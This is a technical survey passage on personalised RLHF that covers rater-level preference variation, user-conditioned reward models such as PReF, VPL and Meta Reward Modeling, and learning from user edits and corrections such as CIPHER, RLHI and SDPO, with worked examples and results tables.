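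Using paragraphs instead of bullet points had the largest spread, with τ = 0.42, while no other feature exceeded 0.22. Most raters strongly preferred lists, and paragraphs lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points on average, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A pooled model would give those raters lists too. Movva and colleagues left out coding questions and others with objectively correct answers, so we cannot tell from their results how many programmers share Ana's taste.

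The most widely shared preference was for direct answers that stay on topic. Being direct and on topic raised a response's chance of winning by 36 points in Community Alignment and had similar effects elsewhere. On political subjects, PRISM raters generally liked a neutral tone but disliked responses that declined to give any opinion.

Raters' attitudes to safety differed sharply between datasets. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare models, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. The two groups of raters saw different prompts and had different reasons for taking part, so the difference does not measure how much individuals within one group disagree.

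### Many raters or many comparisons from each

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that helps to decide how to divide them among m raters who make n comparisons each. For a reward model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L − L̂| ≤ (1 / 3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18 · g · m · ( V_within / n + V_between ) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

L̂ is the model's average loss on the collected comparisons, and L is its average loss across all users and prompts, with losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bound limits how misleading L̂ can be as an estimate of L. V_within is how much the loss varies across a single rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_between is how much average loss varies between raters. When training selects the model from many candidates, a similar bound holds with a larger g, which grows only with the logarithm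 of the number of meaningfully different candidates.

When m is large, the bound is roughly proportional to

√( ( V_within / n + V_between ) / m )

If V_within = 0.2 and V_between = 0.05, this error term is √(0.052 / 100) ≈ 0.023 with 100 raters making 100 comparisons each, and √(0.09 / 2,000) ≈ 0.007 with 2,000 raters making 5 each. At 95% confidence, the full bound falls from 0.075 to 0.019.

The within-rater part of the expression, V_within / (n · m), is the same however 10,000 comparisons are divided among raters. Only more raters can reduce the between-rater part, V_between / m. Even if the 100 raters made unlimited comparisons, the error term would still be 0.022. For a total of 10,000 comparisons, the error term is smallest when 10,000 people make one each.

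But one comparison reveals almost nothing about the person who made it. The uncertainty about a single rater's average loss is √(V_within / n), which falls only as that rater does more work:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Error term for the population | Uncertainty about one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.04 |

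A user-conditioned reward model needs several choices from each person to learn which differences between people recur. In an experiment with simulated raters, Barreto and colleagues' model predicted about 70% of a new user's choices after seeing 10 of that user's comparisons. It adapted well with 30 and gained only slightly from more. The simulated raters applied fixed likes and dislikes without error. Real people are less consistent, so the model may need more comparisons from each of them. For 10,000 comparisons, about 500 raters with 20 each seems a reasonable compromise.

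A developer could collect a few comparisons from many people and a longer series from a smaller panel. Movva and colleagues split Community Alignment's annotators in a similar way, learning general preferences from the half who had contributed least, then fitting personal weights for the others from up to 16 conversations each. Personalising only the choice between paragraphs and lists improved AUC, a measure of how well a model's predictions separate chosen from rejected responses, by up to 1.1%.

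### What to record

Every comparison should include a rater ID that stays the same across sessions but does not identify the person. Demographic labels are a poor substitute. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency explained how PRISM raters used the scale. Only gender had a detectable effect, accounting for 1.8% of the variation in how generously people scored.

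The developer should show some prompts, with the same candidate responses, to ten or more raters each to see how often people disagree. The candidates should differ in ways that the assistant might later adjust for each user, such as whether code comes with an explanation.

The developer should also show some pairs to the same person again, preferably days later and with the order of the responses switched. If 5% of the 10,000 comparisons are repeats, those 500 would measure a consistency rate near 70% to within about four percentage points. Clicks and time spent cannot replace these judgements. In the PRISM follow-up, the model a participant addressed first or talked to most matched her stated preference only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants were also more comfortable with personalisation based on ratings and stated preferences than with methods that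 inferred their tastes from other data.

Finally, raters should be able to say why they chose a response. Repeated ratings cannot show that people understand the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A written reason can reveal this difference. It can also show whether Ana chose the bare code because she dislikes explanations or because the explanation beside the other version was wrong.

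## Training a reward model that takes the user into account

A user-conditioned reward model adds one input to the formulas of standard RLHF. The score becomes r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(user u prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u) )

The loss is the same as before, except that each comparison now includes the ID of the person who made it. Ana's choice of bare code no longer contradicts another rater's choice of the explained version, because the model scores responses separately for each person.

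Personalising a reward model is difficult because each user supplies so little data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a separate reward model for one user needed more than 500 comparisons from that user to perform well. Practical designs therefore learn most of the model from all users' comparisons and fit only a small part, usually a user vector, to the individual. They differ in how they obtain the vector and how they use it to compute the score.

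### Scores as weighted sums of features

Shenfeld and colleagues arrived independently at the weighted-sum design of Barreto and colleagues and called it PReF:

r(x, y, u) = λ_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a language model whose last layer outputs several numbers, called features, instead of one. The user vector λ_u holds one weight per feature. Nobody has to name the features in advance. Training adjusts φ and all the raters' vectors together until the weighted sums of the features predict what each rater chose.

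Rater IDs seem to matter at this stage as well as later. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary pooled reward model and fitted personal weights to its internal features, using 10 comparisons from each new user. Accuracy was 62.9%, against 62.6% with no adaptation. Features trained with rater IDs reached 70.5%. Part of the gap may be due to the number of weights to fit, since the pooled model had 1,024 features and the other model had 32. Still, a developer shouldn't expect to personalise an existing reward model just by refitting its last layer for each user.

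Shenfeld and colleagues treat training as a matrix problem. Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, in which an entry is 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The model assumes that the probabilities behind these entries are

P = σ( ΛᵀΦ )

where the columns of Λ are the user vectors and the columns of Φ are the differences in features between the two responses. If we knew P, we could undo the sigmoid and factor the result with standard methods. In practice we have only scattered ones and zeros, and have to fit two unknowns that multiply each other. Such problems have many local optima, so the result depends heavily on where training starts.

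PReF starts from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the observed table, which finds the product of two thin matrices that is closest to the table. The developer trains φ to reproduce the matrix that describes the response pairs, then adjusts both halves of the product to fit the choices. Across ten runs, accuracy varied much more without the SVD, especially for new users. The method needs several people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's raters rarely did, so Shenfeld and colleagues filled in the table with simulated choices. Community Alignment, in which many raters judged the same prompts, looks better suited.

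The factorisation is not unique. For any invertible matrix R,

ΛᵀΦ = ( ΛᵀR⁻¹ )( RΦ )

so very different features and weights can make identical predictions. Doubling every feature and halving every weight changes nothing. Nor does replacing the features "brevity" and "explanation" with their sum and their difference. A user vector of (1.5, −1.5) then becomes (0, 1.5), although the user's preferences are the same. PReF adds an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of the user vectors. This settles the scale and makes training more stable, but a rotation of the features leaves those lengths unchanged. The penalty therefore can't ensure that any single feature corresponds to something a person would recognise.

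More features can capture more detail, but fitting their weights takes more comparisons. With 40 comparisons per simulated PRISM user, PReF improved little beyond six features. Barreto and colleagues needed at least 32 features to stay accurate when their simulated raters disagreed most.

### Fitting Ana's weights by hand

With φ frozen, fitting a new user's λ is ordinary logistic regression. Any local optimum is also a global optimum, and the problem is small enough to work through by hand.

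Suppose the features are brevity and explanation, and Ana's vector starts at (0, 0), so that every response scores zero. Ana makes three choices. Each time, the response she picks is one unit higher on brevity and one unit lower on explanation than the other, a feature difference of Δ = (1, −1). A single choice pushes the weights by

( 1 − σ(λ · Δ) ) · Δ

The factor in front is the probability that the model gave to the choice she did not make, so surprising choices push harder. At the start it is 0.5, and each choice contributes (0.5, −0.5). One gradient step of size 1 adds up the three contributions:

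λ = (0, 0) + 3 × (0.5, −0.5) = (1.5, −1.5)

For the next pair with the same difference, the bare code's score is higher by 1.5 × 1 + (−1.5) × (−1) = 3, so the predicted probability that Ana picks it is σ(3) = 0.95.

Further steps would keep raising this figure, because three unanimous choices fit best if Ana is infinitely certain. The L2 penalty prevents this by subtracting half the squared length of λ from the log-likelihood, so the weights settle near (0.65, −0.65) and the prediction settles at 78%. People often reverse their own choices, so 78% may be the more sensible conclusion from three clicks.

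The three choices don't show whether Ana dislikes explanations or dislikes long answers, because brevity and explanation always changed together. The model therefore gives them equal weight. When it compares a long piece of bare code with a short explained one, it calculates a lead of −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 and predicts 50%.

### Choosing the next question

PReF picks the pair of responses about which its prediction is least certain. It keeps a matrix of what the user's earlier choices have revealed,

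H = κI + Σ σ′(λ · Δ_s) Δ_s Δ_sᵀ

in which Δ_s is the feature difference in question s, κ is the weight of the penalty, I is the identity matrix and σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). The uncertainty about a new pair with difference Δ is proportional to

√( Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ )

After Ana's three choices, with κ = 0.02, this value is 2.6 for another pair with difference (1, −1) and 10 for one with difference (1, 1). PReF would therefore show her the latter pair, a short answer with an explanation and a long answer without one. If she picks the long answer, a further step on that choice alone moves her weights to (1, −2), so explanations now affect her predicted preferences more than length does.

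With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) used a related rule that picks the set of questions expected to reveal the most about the user. It halved the number of questions needed in simulated navigation. Both results assume that users will answer questions they didn't ask for and will judge contrived pairs as they would ordinary ones.

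### Inferring or storing the vector

Variational preference learning (VPL), the 2024 method of Poddar and colleagues, does no fitting when a new user arrives. An extra network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's comparisons and puts out a probability distribution over user vectors. The system draws a vector v from that distribution and feeds it, together with a numerical summary of the prompt and response, to a small network that returns the score. Training maximises

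E[ log σ( r(x, y₁, v) − r(x, y₂, v) ) ] − KL( q(v | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(v) )

where y₁ is the response the user chose, q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed distribution that serves as the starting assumption about any user. The first term rewards vectors that predict the user's other choices. The second holds q close to p unless the comparisons justify a move. The spread of q also indicates how unsure the model still is about the person. Because the score need not be a weighted sum, VPL can in principle represent preferences that interact, but the encoder works well only for users similar to those it saw in training.

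*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its encoder estimates the weights for shared reward features, and the uncertainty in those weights, in a single pass. PReF instead runs an optimisation and returns one estimate of the weights.

The simplest way to get a vector is to store one for each known user. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called P-RLHF, which represents the vector as ten artificial tokens and places them in front of the prompt. Each user's tokens are the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal offset. In a variant for large populations, each user has a mixture of 10 or 100 shared vectors instead. Li and colleagues trained the policy directly, with a version of DPO that averages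 two losses, one calculated with the personal tokens and one with only the shared part. A user who joins after training gets only the shared part until the developer trains again, unless she has described her preferences in text.

### Learning where to start

Starting Ana at (0, 0) ignores what the developer already knows about most users. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which learns the starting weights instead. For each training user, the system takes one gradient step from the shared starting weights on a tenth of the user's comparisons and measures the loss on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the features to reduce this loss, so that a single step from those weights helps.

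In the hand-worked case, starting the weights at (−1.1, 1.1) would encode the majority's taste. Bare code then has a lead of −2.2, so the model predicts a 10% chance that Ana prefers it, which matches the share of raters who do. Because the model gave her first three choices such a low probability, each one moves the weights by 0.9 instead of 0.5. After one step the weights are (1.6, −1.6), and the predicted chance that she prefers bare code is 96%. Ana would get explained code until she gave feedback, and three choices would be enough to switch her to bare code.

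Cai and colleagues also give extra weight to users whom the adapted model still predicts badly, multiplying each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ). The cutoff τ is the median loss of the users in the batch, and γ makes the change in weight gradual. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users only slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%. Each new user had only about three test conversations, so chance alone would put some of them well below 50%.

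### From a personal score to a response

A reward model only scores responses, so the policy still has to generate one that scores highly for Ana. The easiest way is reranking (also called best-of-n), where the policy generates n responses and the system returns the one with the highest personal score. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 responses per prompt from two Gemma 2 models. As n grew, simulated users more often preferred the personal model's pick to the pooled model's.

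Reranking can't return a response that the policy never wrote. After optimisation against pooled ratings, the policy in the earlier example explained its code 98.78% of the time, so 61% of batches of 40 independent responses would contain no code without an explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this by asking GPT-4o to rewrite its answer in many styles before choosing. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) puts the user's profile in the prompt when generating the candidates, then uses a small ranker to pick the one closest to what the user would have written. The ranker needed no labelled comparisons from the user, and on three datasets it matched VPL, the strongest reward model of its kind in the test.

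Decoding-time steering adjusts the policy's output as it is generated. For each possible next token, a second model estimates how well the finished response would score, and the system raises the probability of tokens with higher estimates. When the code is complete, for example, Ana's weights would favour stopping over starting a paragraph of explanation. Because her score is a weighted sum of features, the second model can forecast the same features for every user, and the system combines the forecasts using her weights. The shared policy's parameters don't change, but the system does extra computation at every token and must be able to alter the token probabilities, which many commercial models don't allow.

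In conditioned training, the policy takes the user vector as an input and learns to score well for many vectors. P-RLHF works this way. Poddar and colleagues did the same for simulated robots, but for language they tested only the reward model. Once trained, such a policy needs hardly more compute to run than an ordinary one.

Conditioned training can give users with the same tastes rewards on very different scales. With β = 1, a lead of 3 for bare code gives odds of about 20 to 1. If another user has the same tastes but a vector ten times as long, the lead is 30 and the odds are about ten trillion to one. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the raw score with the average probability that a response beats others, which always lies between 0 and 1.

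A policy can take even a correctly learned preference too far. Li and colleagues trained P-RLHF on simulated choices from ten annotators, seven of whom always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The policy learned to write nothing for the three who preferred shorter summaries. Li and colleagues count this as a success because an empty response is the shortest possible and no training example was empty, but a programmer who asked for shorter answers would disagree.

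### How many comparisons a new user needs

Barreto and colleagues report the clearest figures, using simulated raters. Each rater had fixed likes and dislikes about 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. The test used 500 raters who were not in the training data.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (pooled reward model) | 63% |
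| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 90 | 79% |

With five comparisons or fewer, the personal model did worse than the pooled one. An assistant built this way should either keep using the pooled scores until a user has made perhaps ten choices, or start from learned weights as Cai and colleagues do.

Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise and formal answers. PReF's score for new users rose from 77% after 5 choices to 85% after 20, while VPL's rose only from 78% to 80%, which suggests that VPL's encoder made poor use of additional comparisons. VPL's best-known result also used simulated users. Poddar and colleagues simulated one user who judged responses by helpfulness and another who judged them by honesty, and kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed. VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly and a pooled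 model 50%. But no pooled model could have beaten chance on such pairs, and VPL only had to identify which of two users from its training data was choosing. With four users, its accuracy was 61%.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still evaluates personal reward models on both of Poddar and colleagues' datasets, as well as on PersonalLLM, in which combinations of existing reward models stand in for people. Simulated users always follow a rule, and the experimenters choose rules that conflict, so personalisation looks easier and more valuable than it may be with real people.

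### Results with real people

Cai and colleagues compared several designs on real people's choices, using PRISM and a set of ratings of Reddit summaries by 40 annotators. They left half the people out of training. The models adapted to each of these people from about three conversations in PRISM or 50 comparisons of summaries.

| Reward model | PRISM, new users | Reddit summaries, new users |
|---|---|---|
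| Pooled | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| LoRe (weighted features, with weights that are positive and sum to one) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| PAL (each user is a mixture of prototypes) | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same underlying model | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer underlying model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

On PRISM, the older methods did no better than a model that ignores the user. Meta Reward Modeling gained 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on the summaries when it used the same underlying model as most of the other methods. Part of its larger headline gain comes from using a newer underlying model. When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights without a learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model's.

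*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its pooled linear model predicted 65.8% of people's choices. Adding the priorities each person had reported using sliders lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, and training on the people with the most similar stated priorities lowered it by 0.11. Replacing the linear model with a more flexible pooled one, which used no information about individuals, raised accuracy by 1.11 points. A developer with datasets like these should probably improve the pooled reward model first.

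Such averages include many people and many prompts for which there is nothing to personalise. A programmer with one strong, simple preference could gain much more than a point, but neither study tested this.

The most favourable result with real people comes from Shenfeld and colleagues. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers in 15 pairs that PReF selected, then made 15 more choices between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a rewritten one that PReF picked for them. The volunteers did not know the task had two parts. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. Some volunteers preferred them almost every time, and others were close to indifferent. PReF's features came from the 84 simulated users, so features learned from a simulation can carry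 over to people.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain because no volunteer saw a rewrite that PReF had picked for someone else. They may have liked rewritten answers in general. The instructions also limited both answers to one short paragraph, which left little room for preferences about length. The larger PRISM follow-up by Kirk and colleagues included a pooled model trained on the same people's choices, so the user-vector model's narrow lead in that study is better evidence of what the user vector adds.

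### Placing the examples in the prompt

A developer might skip the user vector, put Ana's past choices in a prompt, and ask a capable language model which response she would prefer. Barreto and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, giving each model ten comparisons from a simulated user. Both performed at chance, while the reward-feature model got about 70% right. The test was difficult for the language models because it used preferences that are hard to guess, such as one based on the share of adverbs. But the examples did not help with a more natural preference either. For a simulated user who judged only by helpfulness, Gemini scored 63% without examples and 62% with ten. The language models appear to have relied on their own standard for a good answer.

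Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may learn more from examples. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge responses for a particular user, still found that no model scored above 76% in any subject area, with Gemini 3 Flash doing best. Larger models were not reliably better, as a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat a 20-billion version from the same family in all three areas.

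*P-GenRM* (2026) separates the benefit of training from the benefit of information about the user. On PRISM, Llama 3.1 70B prompted as a judge predicted 54.0% of choices, and 54.2% when the prompt included the user's demographics. A pooled reward model fine-tuned from the same model reached 63.4%. Prompted judges therefore do poorly on this data mostly because they haven't been trained on people's choices.

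A written instruction to the policy works better than examples given to a judge. Shenfeld and colleagues generated responses using the instructions PRISM participants had written for their ideal assistant, and these responses beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But the judge was a language model playing each participant, and the policy was a 7-billion-parameter model, which may follow instructions less well than the assistants people now use. If Ana can state her preference in one sentence, a developer has little reason to infer it from ten clicks. A user vector is more useful for tastes that people can't easily put into words. Systems that write text summaries of a user try to capture those tastes in words.

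### What a user vector cannot hold

Ana's vector can represent a preference only if the features distinguish the responses she prefers from the ones she doesn't. If she wants tabs instead of spaces but no feature responds to indentation, both versions have the same φ and therefore the same score whatever her weights are, and even a thousand corrections would leave the prediction at 50%. A correction that only partly matches a feature can do more harm. If the model had a feature for brevity but none for explanation, it would treat her dislike of explanations as a preference for short responses, and might then give higher scores to code without error handling.

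Exceptions cause the same problem. Ana may want explanations when she is learning a new language. Her weights are the same for every prompt, so the model can represent this exception only if one of its features already combines explanation with an unfamiliar language. Adding features would cover more such cases, but Ana would have to supply more comparisons to fit the extra weights. Cai and colleagues note that their method also assumes that tastes stay fixed, and that a policy has more opportunity to exploit errors in a reward model fitted to a small amount of narrow feedback.

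A vector is also hard for its owner to inspect. The pair (1.5, −1.5) makes sense because we named its two features, but the features in a trained model may be arbitrary mixtures. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the main directions in which responses vary and had GPT-4 describe the extremes of each, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". These labels describe general tendencies, and changing one number in a vector might alter several of them. *FaST* (2025) gives every feature its own frozen reward model and learns only the user's weights. If each feature has a plain description, Ana could check her weights and change one, but only for features on the list.

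To withdraw a single correction, the system has to keep Ana's original comparisons and refit the vector without that correction. She also rarely supplies comparisons. When she writes "just the code from now on", she states which behaviour to change, how to change it and for how long, but this kind of reward model can use her sentence only after it has been converted into a choice between two responses.

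## Turning a user's corrections into a training signal

If Ana gets a date-parsing function followed by three paragraphs of explanation and replies "just the code from now on", her reply shows that she objects to the explanation and not the function, which no rating could show. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluative signals, which score the whole response, from directive signals, such as "you should have checked the file first", which also indicate what should change.

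But nobody has labelled Ana's message as a correction. She could instead have written "now handle time zones", which doesn't criticise the first answer, or changed the subject. Most research on this problem uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, and estimates of how much feedback it contains depend on the definition. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages, and 17% were marked as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as giving no explicit feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also counted messages that retry the same task with added guidance. By that definition, about 38% of follow-ups contain feedback and 55% are new requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) included rephrased requests and requests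 for missing information, and found feedback in the second user message of 30 out of 34 conversations.

Even the lowest of these rates yields a lot of data. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes an automatic method that extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from chat logs. However, automatic labels can be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback they had labelled by hand, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Newer models probably do better. Peng and colleagues checked a sample of labels from gpt-oss-120b and found that most of the messages it had marked as positive or negative really were.

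### Inferring a preference from edits

Ana may delete the explanation and keep the code without writing to the assistant, and an assistant built into her editor can see the change. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed an early way to learn from such edits in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, with a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm called CIPHER. They measure the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens she would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the assistant's version into hers. If Ana deletes a 150-token explanation and changes nothing else, the edit distance is 150. They aim to keep the total edit distance over many requests as low as possible.

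CIPHER learns a user's preferences without changing the language model's weights. It keeps a list of past requests, each with a written guess about what the user wanted. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar past requests, has the language model merge the guesses stored with them into one description, and adds this to the prompt. If the user then edits the response only slightly, CIPHER stores the same description with the new request. If she edits it heavily, CIPHER has the language model infer a preference that would explain her edits, and stores that instead.

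Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the source of each document. For example, this user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The assistant did not know the source. The table gives the total edit distance over 200 documents.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
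| One general preference, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, but the user still made around five times as many changes as when the assistant had the true preference. For summaries, using a single general preference was worse than learning nothing. An assistant that inferred from Ana's deletions that she never wants explanations could fail in the same way when she starts learning a new language.

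An edit shows exactly where the response was wrong and what should replace it, but like a rating, it doesn't show why. Ana might delete an explanation only because she was pasting the code into a file. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. In the summary task, CIPHER's description was closer to the right preference than to any of the four alternatives in only about half of the rounds, compared with 20% for guessing.

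### Rewriting the response to make a preference pair

Written corrections usually reveal more about why a user was dissatisfied, and a developer can convert them into the preference pairs that DPO needs. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with conversations from WildChat. GPT-4 searched 148,715 conversations for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a request for revision, and found them in about 12.8%. It then summarised what each user seemed to want. The response the user had complained about became the rejected one, and a model wrote the preferred one using the summary as an instruction. The resulting dataset, also called WildFeedback, has 20,281 examples.

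Shi and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 500 of these pairs. Without the summary of the user's wishes, it often favoured the response that did not follow them. With the summary, it preferred more than 70% of GPT-4's own rewrites, but only about half of those by smaller models. A judge given no information about the user misses individual preferences, as a pooled reward model does, and a weak model may fail to write what the user asked for.

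Meta's method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), adds information about the user. Jin and colleagues had a language model read each user's past messages and write a persona of up to five points on how they like the assistant to respond. They examined 5,000 personas and found that 50% of users wanted expansive answers, 36% wanted concise ones and 14% had no clear preference.

In one version of RLHI, when a user's follow-up contains feedback, the model uses that feedback to rewrite its earlier response. DPO then uses the rewrite as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one, with the persona added to the prompt.

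For Ana, the preferred response would be the function alone, the rejected response would be the function with its three paragraphs of explanation, and the persona would include "prefers code without explanation". One set of weights can then learn to give code alone to users with that persona and explained code to everyone else, but only if the persona includes the preference.

The second version, user-based rewards, also works for requests the user gave no feedback on. The model writes 64 responses, a reward model that takes the persona as input scores each one, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair. The reward model can therefore use what Ana said on Monday to score responses to a request she made on Tuesday and didn't comment on.

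Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with both versions and tested it on the held-out conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each of its responses with ChatGPT's original response. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the Llama model won when its prompt included a persona.

| Training | Fit to the persona | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
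| Rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 54.6 | 40.4 | 47.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 62.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |
| Reward model without the persona | 54.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| Reward model with the persona | 62.3 | 44.7 | 52.5 |

Guided rewrites improved fit by 23 points. About 15 of those points came simply from training on new responses, and the other 8 came from the users' feedback. Both the model and the judge worked from summaries of the same conversation history, so a mistaken summary could mislead them in the same way. The original users never saw the new responses, but ten other people compared some of them and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 73% and 74% of the time.

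To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones written by Llama. Another weakness of the training data, then, is that some users may appear to complain about faults the new responses don't have.

### Hindsight distillation

A preference pair labels each response as a whole. If the rewrite drops the explanation but also renames a variable, DPO trains the model towards both changes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) from User Interactions, a method that learns from individual tokens and needs no rewrite. It is a form of hindsight distillation, which trains a model to answer as it would have if it had already seen the user's next message.

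Distillation usually means training one model to imitate a better one. In SDPO the same model plays both parts, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has read the follow-up. The method has four steps:

1. The policy reads the conversation x and writes a response y.
2. The user replies with a message o.
3. The same model reads x again, this time with o added as a future message that should guide its answer. It doesn't write a new response, but computes how likely it would now be to write each token of y.
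4. Training raises the probability of tokens that became more likely in step 3 and lowers the probability of those that became less likely.

The size of each push is the token's advantage,

Aᵢ = log[ π(yᵢ | x, o, y_<i) / π(yᵢ | x, y_<i) ]

where yᵢ is token i of the response and y_<i is everything before it. Suppose Ana replies "just the code" to a response that opened with a filler word. The model had given that word a probability of 0.20, and after reading her message it gives it 0.02. The advantage is ln(0.02 / 0.20) = −2.30, so training makes the word less likely. A content word in the code that rises from 0.30 to 0.60 gets ln(0.60 / 0.30) = +0.69, and training makes it more likely.

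We can also work out the average advantage at the filler word's position. The policy writes the filler 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time it writes something else, and if all the alternatives gain in proportion, each has an advantage of ln(0.98 / 0.80) = +0.20. The average is 0.2 × (−2.30) + 0.8 × 0.20 = −0.30. This average is always the KL divergence between the original and hindsight probabilities with a minus sign in front, so it can't exceed zero and reaches zero only when the two agree. Raising the average advantage is therefore equivalent to lowering

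loss = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_<i) )

The hindsight probabilities stay fixed during each update, so the policy moves towards them. The only extra computation is one more forward pass over text the model has already generated.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate the advantage to the user's hidden reward, the value that a response has for her but that nobody can observe. They assume that she tends to choose follow-ups that are worth more to her,

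p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) · exp( r(x, y, o) ) / Z(x, y)

and that the model takes her message into account exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

π(y | x, o) = π(y | x) · p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

Dividing the second equation by π(y | x), substituting the first and taking logarithms gives

log[ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y)

Averaged over the messages Ana might send, the right-hand side is r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), her hidden reward minus a normalising term. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions idealised, and the normalising term weakens the result further. The corresponding term in DPO cancels because it depends only on the prompt, but this one also depends on the response. If a response were worth 5 to Ana whatever she wrote next, log Z would also be 5 and the advantage would be zero, the same as for a worthless response. The equation helps explain why follow-ups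 carry information about preferences, but it does not guarantee that SDPO gives users what they value most.

### Testing SDPO on real and simulated follow-ups

For the first tests, Kleine Buening and colleagues used the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that contain a follow-up, about 50,000 interactions in total. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the models learned from comments on other models' responses. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

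| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, instruction-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
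| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The smallest model had both the largest gain and the only clear loss, a drop of 1.2 points on maths and coding. Most other changes were small improvements. Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged responses cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitating those responses would not have produced the improvements. These runs combined all users' follow-ups in one model, so they are evidence that models can learn from real corrections but don't test personalisation.

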